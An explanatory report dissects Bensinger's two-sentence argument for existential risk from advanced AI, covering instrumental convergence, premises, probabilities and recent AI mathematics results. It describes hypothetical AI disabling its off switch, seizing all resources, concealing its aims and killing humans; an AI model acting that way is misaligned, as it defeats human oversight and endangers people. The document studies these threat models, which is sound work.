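# The short argument for AI existential risk from scientific ability and instrumental subgoals

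## The argument and the terms it uses

The short argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a two-sentence case for expecting advanced AI to kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published it in April 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can reason about any subject a person can. Bensinger first writes that "STEM AI is likely to vastly exceed human STEM abilities, conferring a decisive advantage," where STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In the second sentence, he adds that people are not on track to know how to aim such AI at the goals they intend, and that AI with unintended goals tends to acquire subgoals such as controlling all resources.

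That makes four claims:

1. AI will probably become far better than humans at science and engineering.
2. This superiority will give it a decisive advantage.
3. Developers are not on track to know how to aim such AI at the goals they intend.
4. AI that pursues unintended goals will tend to adopt subgoals such as controlling all resources.

Neither sentence mentions human deaths, so the reader has to infer them. Bensinger gives the reasons earlier in the same essay: human bodies, and the food, water and air that keep them alive, are resources too, and humans are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

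### Where the argument comes from

Bensinger wrote the two sentences in reply to an objection he often heard, that the future is too hard to predict for anyone to be rationally confident that things will go well or badly, since even dozens of arguments that agree might share one hidden mistake. The reply follows a list of ten reasons for worry, which makes up most of his essay. He grants much of the objection. He is not certain of catastrophe, and he calls the outlook extremely dire but not hopeless. But he rejects the idea that no one could reasonably believe even "extremely dire" before the disaster had happened. He argues that many different paths lead to disaster and that the core of the risk is fairly simple, which he shows by fitting it into a tweet.

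The short argument partly answers the objection that "this is too complicated to be confident about", because a reader can keep its four claims in mind and challenge them one at a time. It doesn't settle how confident to be, since each claim is a forecast about technology that did not exist in 2023, and a short forecast can still be wrong. Bensinger himself accepts that the details matter for the exact level of risk.

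He said he wrote the essay to summarise his own top reasons for worry, not to make the most compelling case he could for other people. He did not expect such a quick overview to make readers as confident as he was, except perhaps those who had read other work on AI risk, including work by optimists. Readers who find the two sentences unconvincing are therefore reacting roughly as he expected, and critics who answer only those sentences are addressing a weak version of the case.

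The parts of the argument are older than 2023. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppably powerful through its intellect and the technologies it could develop, so it was crucial to give it human-friendly motivations. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI with harmless goals would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that some people at his lectures angrily disputed it.

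In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence, and paired it with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both to a wider public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a long series of essays on why aiming such systems would be hard. Bensinger had been sending people to one of them, *AGI Ruin*, but wrote his own piece because Yudkowsky's was fairly long and dwelt more on specific technical problems than on the basics. Bensinger mostly condensed the argument, and he chose to build it around scientific ability. In a follow-up of May 7, 2023, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he set out the case in five premises for the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for an explicit version.

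### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly bad and permanent loss of humanity's future. Permanence separates it from ordinary disasters, from which people can recover. Bensinger puts extinction first because anyone can easily see why it is bad. In the May follow-up, he says it is more important to him that such AI would probably create nothing of significant value in humanity's place.

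Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific, economic and military ones. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat any grandmaster but cannot plan a dinner party. A superintelligence would outperform people by as wide a margin as the chess program does, but at everything they do.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Those situations cause most of the difficulty. Developers can observe a system during training and testing, but the short argument concerns what it does later, when it has far more power. Similarly, a firm can watch a new bookkeeper closely for her first month, but it needs to know how she will behave in her tenth year, when she alone holds the passwords and nobody checks her work.

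The fourth claim depends on the distinction between final goals and instrumental subgoals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental subgoal because it helps with something else. Bostrom illustrates the difference with tax returns. Hardly anyone values a completed tax form for itself, but people with very different ambitions file one because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly all of those ambitions. The usual machine example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. An article in Scientific American explains that the robot cannot deliver the coffee if it is off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody designed it to want to survive.

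Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will share many instrumental subgoals. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for these because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel, and people pay their taxes without feeling any such urge. Similarly, claim four of the short argument does not require AI to be ambitious, hostile or even conscious. The word "goal" only has to mean what Bensinger means by it, which is that a system selects outputs that competently steer the world towards some particular state.

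A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, whatever they do. For example, a parent can get a toddler to leave the playground whatever the toddler tries. Whether a capability gives its holder such an advantage depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Bensinger's tweet-length version has only "a decisive advantage", but he uses the full term in the May follow-up, so it is reasonable to read claim two in the strong sense.

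### Why the threshold is science

Bensinger's full name for this AI is STEM-level AGI, which he defines in the follow-up as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as humans.

Bensinger had two reasons for not simply writing "AGI". One was that the term had become too vague. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, might already count as AGI on some definitions, and he did not think it was in the dangerous range. This is a common complaint about the term. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that people who seem to agree on what AGI is actually disagree about whether it must match humans or exceed them, whether it must handle all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether the test is doing paid work or learning new things efficiently.

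His other reason is that he thinks most of the power lies in science. He usually uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics). A single set of abilities, which evolved for other purposes, opened up all the sciences at once. He also expects a reasoner with all the sciences to be worth much more than the sum of specialists, because an insight in one field can lead to dozens in others. He contrasts this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, which reasons very well but only about sequences of positions on a board. He holds that reasoning efficiently about the physical world requires solving at least some problems of a different kind.

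In the MIRI essay, he names two feats that he expects to see automated only after someone has built STEM-level AGI, if ever. One is open-heart surgery with a high success rate in a messy, ordinary operating theatre. The other is matching smart humans in a specific hard science across all the work they do in it. He allows that a narrow system might manage either in principle, but he very strongly expects people to find general reasoners first, because evolution also arrived at general intelligence early in the history of technology.

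Focusing on scientific ability makes the argument more definite, but it largely leaves out dangers from other abilities. An AI that was brilliant at persuasion or hacking but mediocre at physics could still do enormous harm.

### What counts as STEM-level

"Basic mental machinery" is vague, as Bensinger admits. He doesn't think GPT-4 had it, but someone could argue that it did in some sense, much as the mathematician John von Neumann, when very young, already had what later developed into his adult abilities. Having the machinery also differs from having the knowledge. A STEM-level system might be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it had never learned the field.

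So he offers an alternative test, the second of the two feats above, which doesn't require looking inside the system. AI is STEM-level if it can match smart human performance in one hard science, across all the scientific work that humans do in that field. He thinks one science is enough because he expects a system that good to generalise to the other sciences and to anything else people can reason about. This test is much easier to apply than the original definition, but the two are equivalent only if his expectation is right. A machine that matched chemists at all of chemistry but was incompetent at everything else would pass the test without having the general ability that the definition requires.

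One commenter on the follow-up thought the term was too ambiguous, given that the whole argument depends on it. The commenter asked whether "par-human" means on a par with one human or with all of humanity combined and, if one, whether that is the median person or somebody at the 99.999th percentile. They also asked whether the system must be able to run experiments and handle physical tools. Another reader objected that STEM is a domain, not a level, so "STEM-level" could mean anything from high school upwards.

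Bensinger's answers narrow the term to a comparison with a single working scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science, not necessarily of Nobel Prize standard. Asked for a percentile, he said he wasn't sure and suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates. He was firmer about wanting the definition to include running laboratory experiments and using physical tools. He said he did not know what the basic machinery consists of. He believed GPT-4 lacked some of it because of his overall impression of how GPT-4's output differed from that of top scientists, and he did not claim to have a detailed model of how general intelligence works.

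He also proposed another way to picture the threshold for STEM-level AI. He thinks a million chimpanzees would fail to build a superintelligence even with billions of years, unless they evolved different minds along the way, but that top human scientists would succeed given enough time. He is mostly happy to call an AI system STEM-level if it would also succeed given enough time, data and infrastructure, though he regards this as neither a necessary nor a strictly sufficient condition.

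The answer about laboratory work makes the biggest practical difference. A system that could prove new theorems and design new molecules but not operate lab equipment would not meet the definition. Yet Bensinger warns in the same post that people who do physical work for an AI are in effect its hands. If so, a system with willing helpers but no robotics could pose the danger he describes before it met his definition. I would therefore keep physical lab work in the definition, but not assume that a system is safe because it can't do that work.

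The same commenter also asked why humans, if they count as STEM-level, can't already do the drastic things that Bensinger expects of STEM-level AGI. Bensinger replied that at least some humans do count, and that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't do those things either. He worries that developers will get from the weakest such systems to far more powerful ones within a few years. The arrival of an AI as good as a capable scientist would therefore not confirm the short argument, which depends on AI quickly going well past that point.

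The two sentences skip steps that must be added before anyone can test the four claims, so this report begins with those steps. It then covers the claims in Bensinger's order, with one extra question before the fourth, which is whether scientific work requires goal-pursuing systems at all. The rest of the report covers the behaviour of current systems, a combined probability, and the shortest wording of the argument that keeps every step.

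## Writing out the unstated steps

Both sentences of the short argument could be true and humanity could still be fine. This holds even if AI far better than human scientists would have a decisive advantage, nobody is learning how to direct it, and any such AI with unintended goals would try to control all resources. Governments might agree never to build such AI. A company might build one that answers chemistry questions brilliantly but pursues no goals. An AI's unintended goals might happen to include keeping people free and well. An AI might control every resource on Earth and still leave people enough to live on and the freedom to run their own affairs. Or its engineers might notice a problem and switch it off before it was strong enough to stop them.

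Each of these stories exploits something that Bensinger left out of the two sentences. On top of the four stated claims, the argument needs five more:

5. Somebody will build such AI and give it room to act.
6. The AI will be goal-directed, and will adjust when obstacles appear.
7. Its unintended goals will not happen to protect people.
8. AI control of resources will kill people or permanently ruin humanity's future.
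9. Nobody will stop the AI in time.

The stated argument already partly contains some of these steps. The phrase "STEM AIs pursuing unintended goals" presupposes that the AI pursues goals. Nobody can stop an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage, so the ninth premise only adds a claim about the period before that, when people could still refuse to build the system, retrain it or turn it off. "We aren't on track" describes where things were heading in April 2023, and the argument requires that this not change enough to affect the outcome.

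The premise that nobody will stop the AI can be a forecast or just an assumption. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki page by a research group that studies the future of AI, treats it as an assumption. The page describes what happens if nobody takes further action against the risk, because it is meant to help people decide whether to act. Such a warning can be correct even if everything turns out well, just as a doctor can be right that an infection is deadly without treatment and then cure it. Bensinger instead forecasts that people probably won't do enough, which is a harder claim to defend.

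### Bensinger's five premises

When Chalmers asked for an explicit version, Bensinger replied that people who expect disaster don't actually get there by a crisp deduction. They have shifted their probabilities in response to many lines of evidence, and different people give most weight to different ones. He wrote out premises anyway so that readers could say which ones they wanted to argue about, and he published without waiting for his MIRI colleagues to endorse them. The premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* are, in shortened form:

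1. Averting instrumental pressures is hard. As a strong default, without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival as an end will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Loading values is hard. As a strong default, without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGI won't value human survival as an end.
3. Early capabilities are high. As a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale early STEM-level AGI until it understands its situation and is able to kill everyone.
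4. Conditional ruin. If it is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will come before the invention of STEM-level AGI, then, given the three defaults, it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
5. Inadequacy. It is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will come before then.

He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of invention, and "invention" means the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year. He thinks the disaster could plausibly come much sooner, perhaps within three months or a year.

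The premises about values and about instrumental pressures address two different ways of making AI safe. Developers could get an AI to care about people, or they could build one that doesn't care about people but also doesn't act on its reasons for getting rid of them. Bensinger thinks an AI is more likely to be safe if it doesn't represent humans internally at all, provided that developers combine this with other measures. He needs both premises because either approach could be enough.

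He also breaks three of the premises into subclaims. Several of them concern a "pivotal act", which means using a powerful AI to prevent other AI systems from destroying the world. The table matches each subclaim to the closest wording in the short argument.

| Premise | Subclaim | Closest words in the short argument |
|---|---|---|
| Averting instrumental pressures is hard | 1a. STEM-level AGI will have goals by default, or at least look from the outside as if it does | "pursuing unintended goals", which assumes that it has goals |
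| | 1b. Most goals that don't specifically value human welfare favour killing everyone once that is cheap and reliable | "tend to have instrumental subgoals", with no mention of killing |
| | 1c. Even careful developers will struggle to remove these pressures from AI strong enough for a pivotal act | None |
| Loading values is hard | 2a. AI won't share human values if nobody tries to align it | "unintended goals" |
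| | 2b. Giving one of the first systems all of humanity's core values is close to impossible | "We aren't on track to knowing how to aim STEM AI" |
| | 2c. Giving it just enough of the right goals to avoid disaster is also hard | The same words |
| | 2d. Getting it to want to carry out a pivotal act, safely, is also hard | The same words |
| Early capabilities are high | 3a. Some early developers will be able to build AI that understands its situation and can gain a decisive strategic advantage | "vastly exceed human STEM abilities, conferring a decisive advantage" |
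| | 3b. If some developers can do this, many soon will be able to | None |
| | 3c. If many can, some will | None |
| Conditional ruin | No subclaims | None: readers supply the "therefore" themselves |
| Inadequacy | No subclaims | "We aren't on track", which covers alignment but not global coordination |

Most of what the short argument leaves out concerns the number of developers. The tweet refers to a single "we" and one kind of AI, while the longer version distinguishes careless developers from careful ones. Subclaims 1a and 1b are about people who make no attempt to give their AI the right goals, so a reader could accept both and still expect a responsible company to succeed. Bensinger replies that the technology will spread within months or years, and that someone careless will eventually run a dangerous system unless the responsible company stops them. He thinks that would take something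 as drastic as a pivotal act, and he expects AI strong enough for that to be very hard to make safe. He acknowledges that 1c, which covers the most safety-conscious people in the world, is a much stronger claim than 1a or 1b.

The five premises also leave out whether and when anyone will invent STEM-level AGI. The conclusion is about early STEM-level AGI and takes its existence for granted. In the MIRI essay, Bensinger writes that STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, but he declines to argue for this, partly because publicly debating how to build it could bring it closer. He would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, presumably because people would then have time for the breakthroughs that the inadequacy premise rules out. A reader who expects a long wait therefore has a reason to reject that premise.

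### Does the conclusion follow?

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. The two-sentence version fails this test, as the stories at the start of this section show. The five-premise version passes because its conditional ruin premise amounts to "if the other four are true, so is the conclusion". Adding a premise of this kind makes any argument valid. For example, "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the bank will fail" together imply that the bank will fail. Doubts about the reasoning are therefore doubts about conditional ruin, because that premise contains the reasoning.

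Deleting every "likely" and "default" shows the argument's structure more clearly. The remaining premises are that the AI does not value human survival, and that any such AI will want to kill everyone if it can, once it understands its situation. This AI does understand its situation and is able to kill everyone. Assuming that a system does whatever it wants to do and can do, the AI kills everyone. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must come from the deleted words or from a word that changes its meaning between steps.

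"Goal" is probably the word whose meaning shifts between premises. One commenter on the five-premise post objected that 1b doesn't follow from 1a, because 1a establishes only that the AI has some preferences and acts on them competently. Those preferences might leave many pairs of outcomes unranked, in which case nobody could predict that the AI would push hard in any one direction. The commenter agreed that such an AI could still be frightening. Bensinger lists 1a and 1b separately, so he isn't making a formal error. But someone who defends 1a using a modest sense of "goal" and then relies on a more demanding sense in 1b hasn't connected the two premises.

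The premise about early capabilities has a similar problem. Another commenter pointed out that it combines two very different abilities, understanding one's situation and killing all humans. An AI might understand its situation years before it could kill everyone. In the meantime, it would have a reason to get rid of people but no means of doing it. People might notice in time, or the AI might conceal its aims, but combining the two abilities in one premise obscures both possibilities.

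### "Likely", "tend to" and "strong default"

Bensinger uses three kinds of qualifier. When he writes that AI is "likely" to surpass human scientists, he expresses a degree of belief about what will happen. "Tend to" describes AI systems with unintended goals as a class, so it doesn't commit him to a claim about any particular system. A "strong default" is what happens unless somebody makes a breakthrough.

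A claim about what a class tends to do is good evidence about a particular AI system only if that system is typical of the class. Dogs tend to bark at strangers, but that is poor evidence about a dog whose owner has spent years training it not to. AI developers also train their systems, so the resulting goals may not be typical of goals in general. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the debate, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss this point, which they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety depends on whether seizing resources would help with the goals that future systems actually have. The philosophers conclude that people who think those goals might as well be arbitrary should give their reasons more clearly than they have so far. Bensinger does make a claim that would fill this gap. He says current machine learning is on track to produce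 things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of very clever people.

If "strong default" means a 90% chance and the three defaults are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the inadequacy premise also has a 90% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 66%, which most people would call "likely" but not "very likely". For the conclusion to reach 90%, each of the four would need a probability of about 97%.

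Independence is a big assumption, though. If each default has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 70%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if all three always fail together. There is reason to expect some correlation, since a single breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work might help both with instilling values and with averting instrumental pressures.

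The risk also depends on the number of developers. Suppose ten groups each build a powerful system, and each system has an independent 20% chance of ending up with dangerous goals. The chance that at least one does is about 89%. Subclaims 3b and 3c are meant to raise the risk in this way. But having more developers raises the risk of disaster only if one dangerous system could cause it even while the other nine tried to prevent it, which is a further claim.

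Bensinger anticipates the objection that three strong defaults might not together justify "very likely". Depending on the purpose of the conversation, he suggests either switching to an explicitly probabilistic argument or stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make the conditional true. Apart from this objection, he thinks the conditional is fairly obvious.

The stipulation makes the conditional true by definition, but it leaves all the difficulty with the three defaults, which now have to be stronger than a reader may have thought when agreeing to them. A reader who accepted them as 85% likely would have to withdraw that agreement. Switching to probabilities is the better reply, because both sides then have to say how confident they are about each step. It also fits Bensinger's own account of why people hold the view.

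The inadequacy premise is also far stronger than the argument needs, as Bensinger admits, because a breakthrough could happen and still not be enough to prevent catastrophe. He keeps the strong version because he thinks disaster looks more overdetermined if even that version is defensible. But he only "weakly" predicts that there will be no breakthroughs, which doesn't support a premise that calls this very likely. The premise should instead say that no *sufficient* breakthrough will come in time. The three defaults then need matching changes, since they currently describe a world with no alignment breakthroughs at all. These changes make the argument longer, but a real, modest advance would no longer defeat it.

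### How other people lay out the argument

Bales and colleagues organise the case around four questions: why AI might seek power, why it might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such a system. The short argument needs an answer to the last question but doesn't give one. They answer that some people won't take the danger seriously, that competition between companies and between governments rewards speed, and that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only once it is in use.

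They also rely much less on scientific ability. They give two ways AI could gain power besides superhuman skill. Software is cheap to copy, so a very large population of merely capable systems could acquire a lot of power by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for instance by letting AI control military drones. A reader who doubts that AI will vastly outdo human scientists could still accept either possibility. The review treats rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI as a separate hypothesis, which would give one reason to expect extremely capable systems.

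The difficulty of aiming AI is central to Bensinger's case but isn't one of their four steps. They raise it when answering the objection that humans can simply design these systems well. Their conclusion is also more modest than Bensinger's. They count a lasting loss of human autonomy or potential as a catastrophe, along with extinction, and they advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility, not proof or very high probability. Plausibility is enough to show that the risk deserves attention, but it can't establish that catastrophe is "very likely", because steps that are each only plausible can support only a plausible conclusion.

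Philosophers have also written the case as a strict chain of conditionals with a deadline of 2100. The first premise is that humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it. If humanity can build such AI, somebody will. If somebody does, some of that AI will be misaligned. If some is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and if it tries, it will succeed. This version adds a date and the step in which someone builds the AI, which Bensinger leaves unstated, and it needs only one misaligned system. The argument is valid, and its last premise is almost true by definition, because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried. The drawback is that this definition already takes human resistance into account, so somebody who thinks that people would fight back and win has to dispute the first premise, which looks like a claim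 about technology.

Katja Grace outlined the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), eight months before Bensinger's tweet, to look for holes in it. Her outline has three steps. First, any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Second, if people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

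Two of her choices make the argument easier to defend than the short version. She uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, whereas Bensinger writes "vastly exceed". Her last step also allows for either a rapid takeover or a gradual one, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are more intelligent than people. The gradual route doesn't require any single system to have a decisive strategic advantage. However, she has no separate step in which people fail to respond.

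She uses "gap" for a hole in the argument that she doesn't know how to fill. It might still be fillable, and somebody may already have filled it in something she hasn't read. One of her gaps affects every version of the argument. Several forces may push AI towards being goal-directed, such as customers who want systems that can be left to get on with a job. The argument needs these forces to make AI goal-directed enough to cause a disaster, but their strength is unknown, and nobody has established how goal-directed a system must be to cause one.

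AI Impacts gives a tidier version of the same outline on its wiki page and calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight". This version applies the step about goal-directedness to "at least some" systems instead of any given system, which makes the step much easier to believe. But the last step still assumes that *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. A few dangerous goal-directed systems among thousands of harmless ones would satisfy the earlier step but not meet the assumption in the last step. Closing this gap would require an argument that a dangerous minority could overpower everyone else, including people helped by the harmless systems.

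### What the argument does not assume

Some objections attack premises the argument doesn't need. The most familiar of these is probably that the AI must be conscious. In the MIRI essay, Bensinger calls it a common misconception that the danger comes from something murky about self-awareness. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he lists many other things that having "goals" doesn't require. The AI doesn't need a model of itself, a single goal, goals that stay the same over time, or a body, since its output could be text. The goal might belong to several systems working together, with people passing messages between them. Bales and colleagues likewise assume neither personhood nor humanlike beliefs and desires.

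Bensinger contrasts goal-directed behaviour with the reflexes of the sphex, a wasp that follows its routines regardless of what they will bring about. The argument therefore doesn't require machines to feel desire, but it would face a serious problem if a critic showed that a machine could do first-rate science with something like the wasp's reflexes.

An unintended goal is one that the developers didn't mean to instil. The other familiar mistake is to read the term as "evil goal", when most unintended goals would sound dull or silly if someone described them. Pursuing a goal may cause harm without malice, as when a council widens a road and destroys a hedgehog's nest without having any view about hedgehogs. Whether an unintended goal is dangerous depends on the argument's other premises.

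Bensinger writes that the AI "will want to kill all humans", but a commenter objected that the natural default is indifference to human survival. An indifferent AI would want people gone only if it was confident that it could replace all the human work that keeps it running. Subclaim 1b already allows for this, because it covers only cases where the AI can kill everyone reliably and at little loss to itself. Killing the people who run the power stations meets neither condition if the AI still needs electricity. The objection is still useful because it means that the AI must be able to maintain an industrial economy without people before the danger of extinction arrives, which makes the premise about early capabilities harder to satisfy.

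"Unintended" can also make the danger sound too narrow. Grace gives the example of an advanced AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue, a goal the company chose deliberately. The AI might serve the company well for a while, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Bensinger's essay distinguishes two problems. Training may produce an AI that doesn't really have the goal its developers chose, and most goals that look desirable would be lethal if a powerful enough AI maximised them. The tweet clearly covers the first problem, but it covers the second only if "intended goals" means what the developers would want after thinking it through, not just the objective they wrote down.

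## Checking the claim that AI will far exceed human scientists

The first of the four stated claims is a forecast about how good AI will get at science and engineering, but the argument also depends on AI passing human scientists quickly. If AI reached the level of a good scientist and stayed near it for thirty years, people could study it, make laws about it and learn from accidents, and the argument would be much less urgent.

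### Why Bensinger expected a jump

Much of Bensinger's case in the MIRI essay is that human brains are badly suited to science. Evolution never selected them for it, beyond rudimentary skills such as telling four objects from five. People can barely multiply two mid-sized numbers in their heads. A machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory and operate on all of them, and Bensinger suspects that some discoveries might occur only to a reasoner that can do this. He also points out that scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances.

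Engineers can train a system specifically for mathematics, and they can give it more hardware. MIRI's *The Problem*, another statement of the institute's case, contrasts this with the human brain, whose size was limited because the birth canal couldn't widen much without making it harder to walk. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Training also takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so a developer with enough to train one AI scientist can probably run a great many copies of it.

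This is good evidence that minds much better at science than ours are possible, but weaker evidence about when anyone will build one. The comparison with an unaided brain is also a little unfair, because AI has to outperform scientists who have used computers for their arithmetic for decades.

Bensinger expects AI to overtake human scientists quickly, much as it overtook Go players, though he notes that Go isn't a representative example. In about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten any professional in a match to being unbeatable by the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human after three days. But Go suits machines unusually well because every game ends with a clear result and a program can play itself millions of times in a few days, whereas a biologist may wait months to learn whether a hypothesis is true. The one-year figure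 also leaves out the decades when Go programs played at an amateur level.

Bensinger also argues more generally that speed, mathematical ability, scaling with hardware and skill at improving hardware would each be enough to make a STEM-level system far more capable than people, even if it had no other advantage at the start. AI would stay near human level only if none of these were enough. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that none was enough would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

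That calculation depends on the four advantages being independent, and a single bottleneck could defeat them all. If a field advances only as fast as somebody can run its experiments, then quicker thinking, better mathematics and extra copies would not get the AI its results any sooner. Progress might also slow around human level, once a system has learned what people know, because developers train AI largely on human writing and often ask human experts to mark its work. This worry is much less serious in subjects where a computer can do the marking.

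People who expect a gradual transition can still expect AI to far exceed human scientists soon after matching them. Bensinger understood Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for predicting a slower transition, to expect decades between GPT-4 and AI as good as human scientists, but not much time between that and superintelligence.

### Mathematics since 2025

Mathematics is the science most like Go, since a computer can check a finished proof, and AI has improved most visibly there. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote the problems and know the answers. On Tier 4, the hardest tier, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had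 reached roughly 88%, according to figures Digital Applied (2026) collected from other sources. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The last two scores come from a corrected version of the test, because Epoch had found many faulty problems in the original. Models had lost marks for correct answers to those problems, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% somewhat overstates the improvement. It can't be by much, because even if the early models had lost half the marks they deserved, the starting score would have been only about 10%. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions, but a model that gets nearly everything right must also be solving most of the problems Epoch withheld.

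These problems have known answers, so solving one isn't a discovery. Epoch's next test used questions that nobody had answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996, and 652 were still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, chose 68 of these that he considered both difficult and significant. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

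Astra solved two of the 68. The four other models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra raised its total to five, at an overall cost of more than $220,000.

A score of two out of 68 hardly looks superhuman, but the Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research. Few human mathematicians would publish much if they had to meet it. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep result that the paper could cite but Lean's library didn't yet contain.

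The count also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29. That figure includes solutions by any person or AI, on any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two. But many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release, and Bloom had picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

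The release came from a model that OpenAI began training on August 28. By September 21, according to OpenAI's announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. It had also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. That problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

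Mathematicians have not finished checking these papers. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven relevant and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

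Even if every result without a Lean proof is worthless, more than 150 of the 372 groups would remain, assuming the 42% applies evenly across them. That would still be an extraordinary output for one model in a few weeks.

Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to check that the code states the question mathematicians care about. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes proof with the written paper and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

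The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in the summer of 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. For the October release, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. The true rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

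On October 26, OpenAI announced more results, including its model's claimed proof that Yang-Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving it sound is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists examined the claim at OpenAI's request and said on November 10 that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

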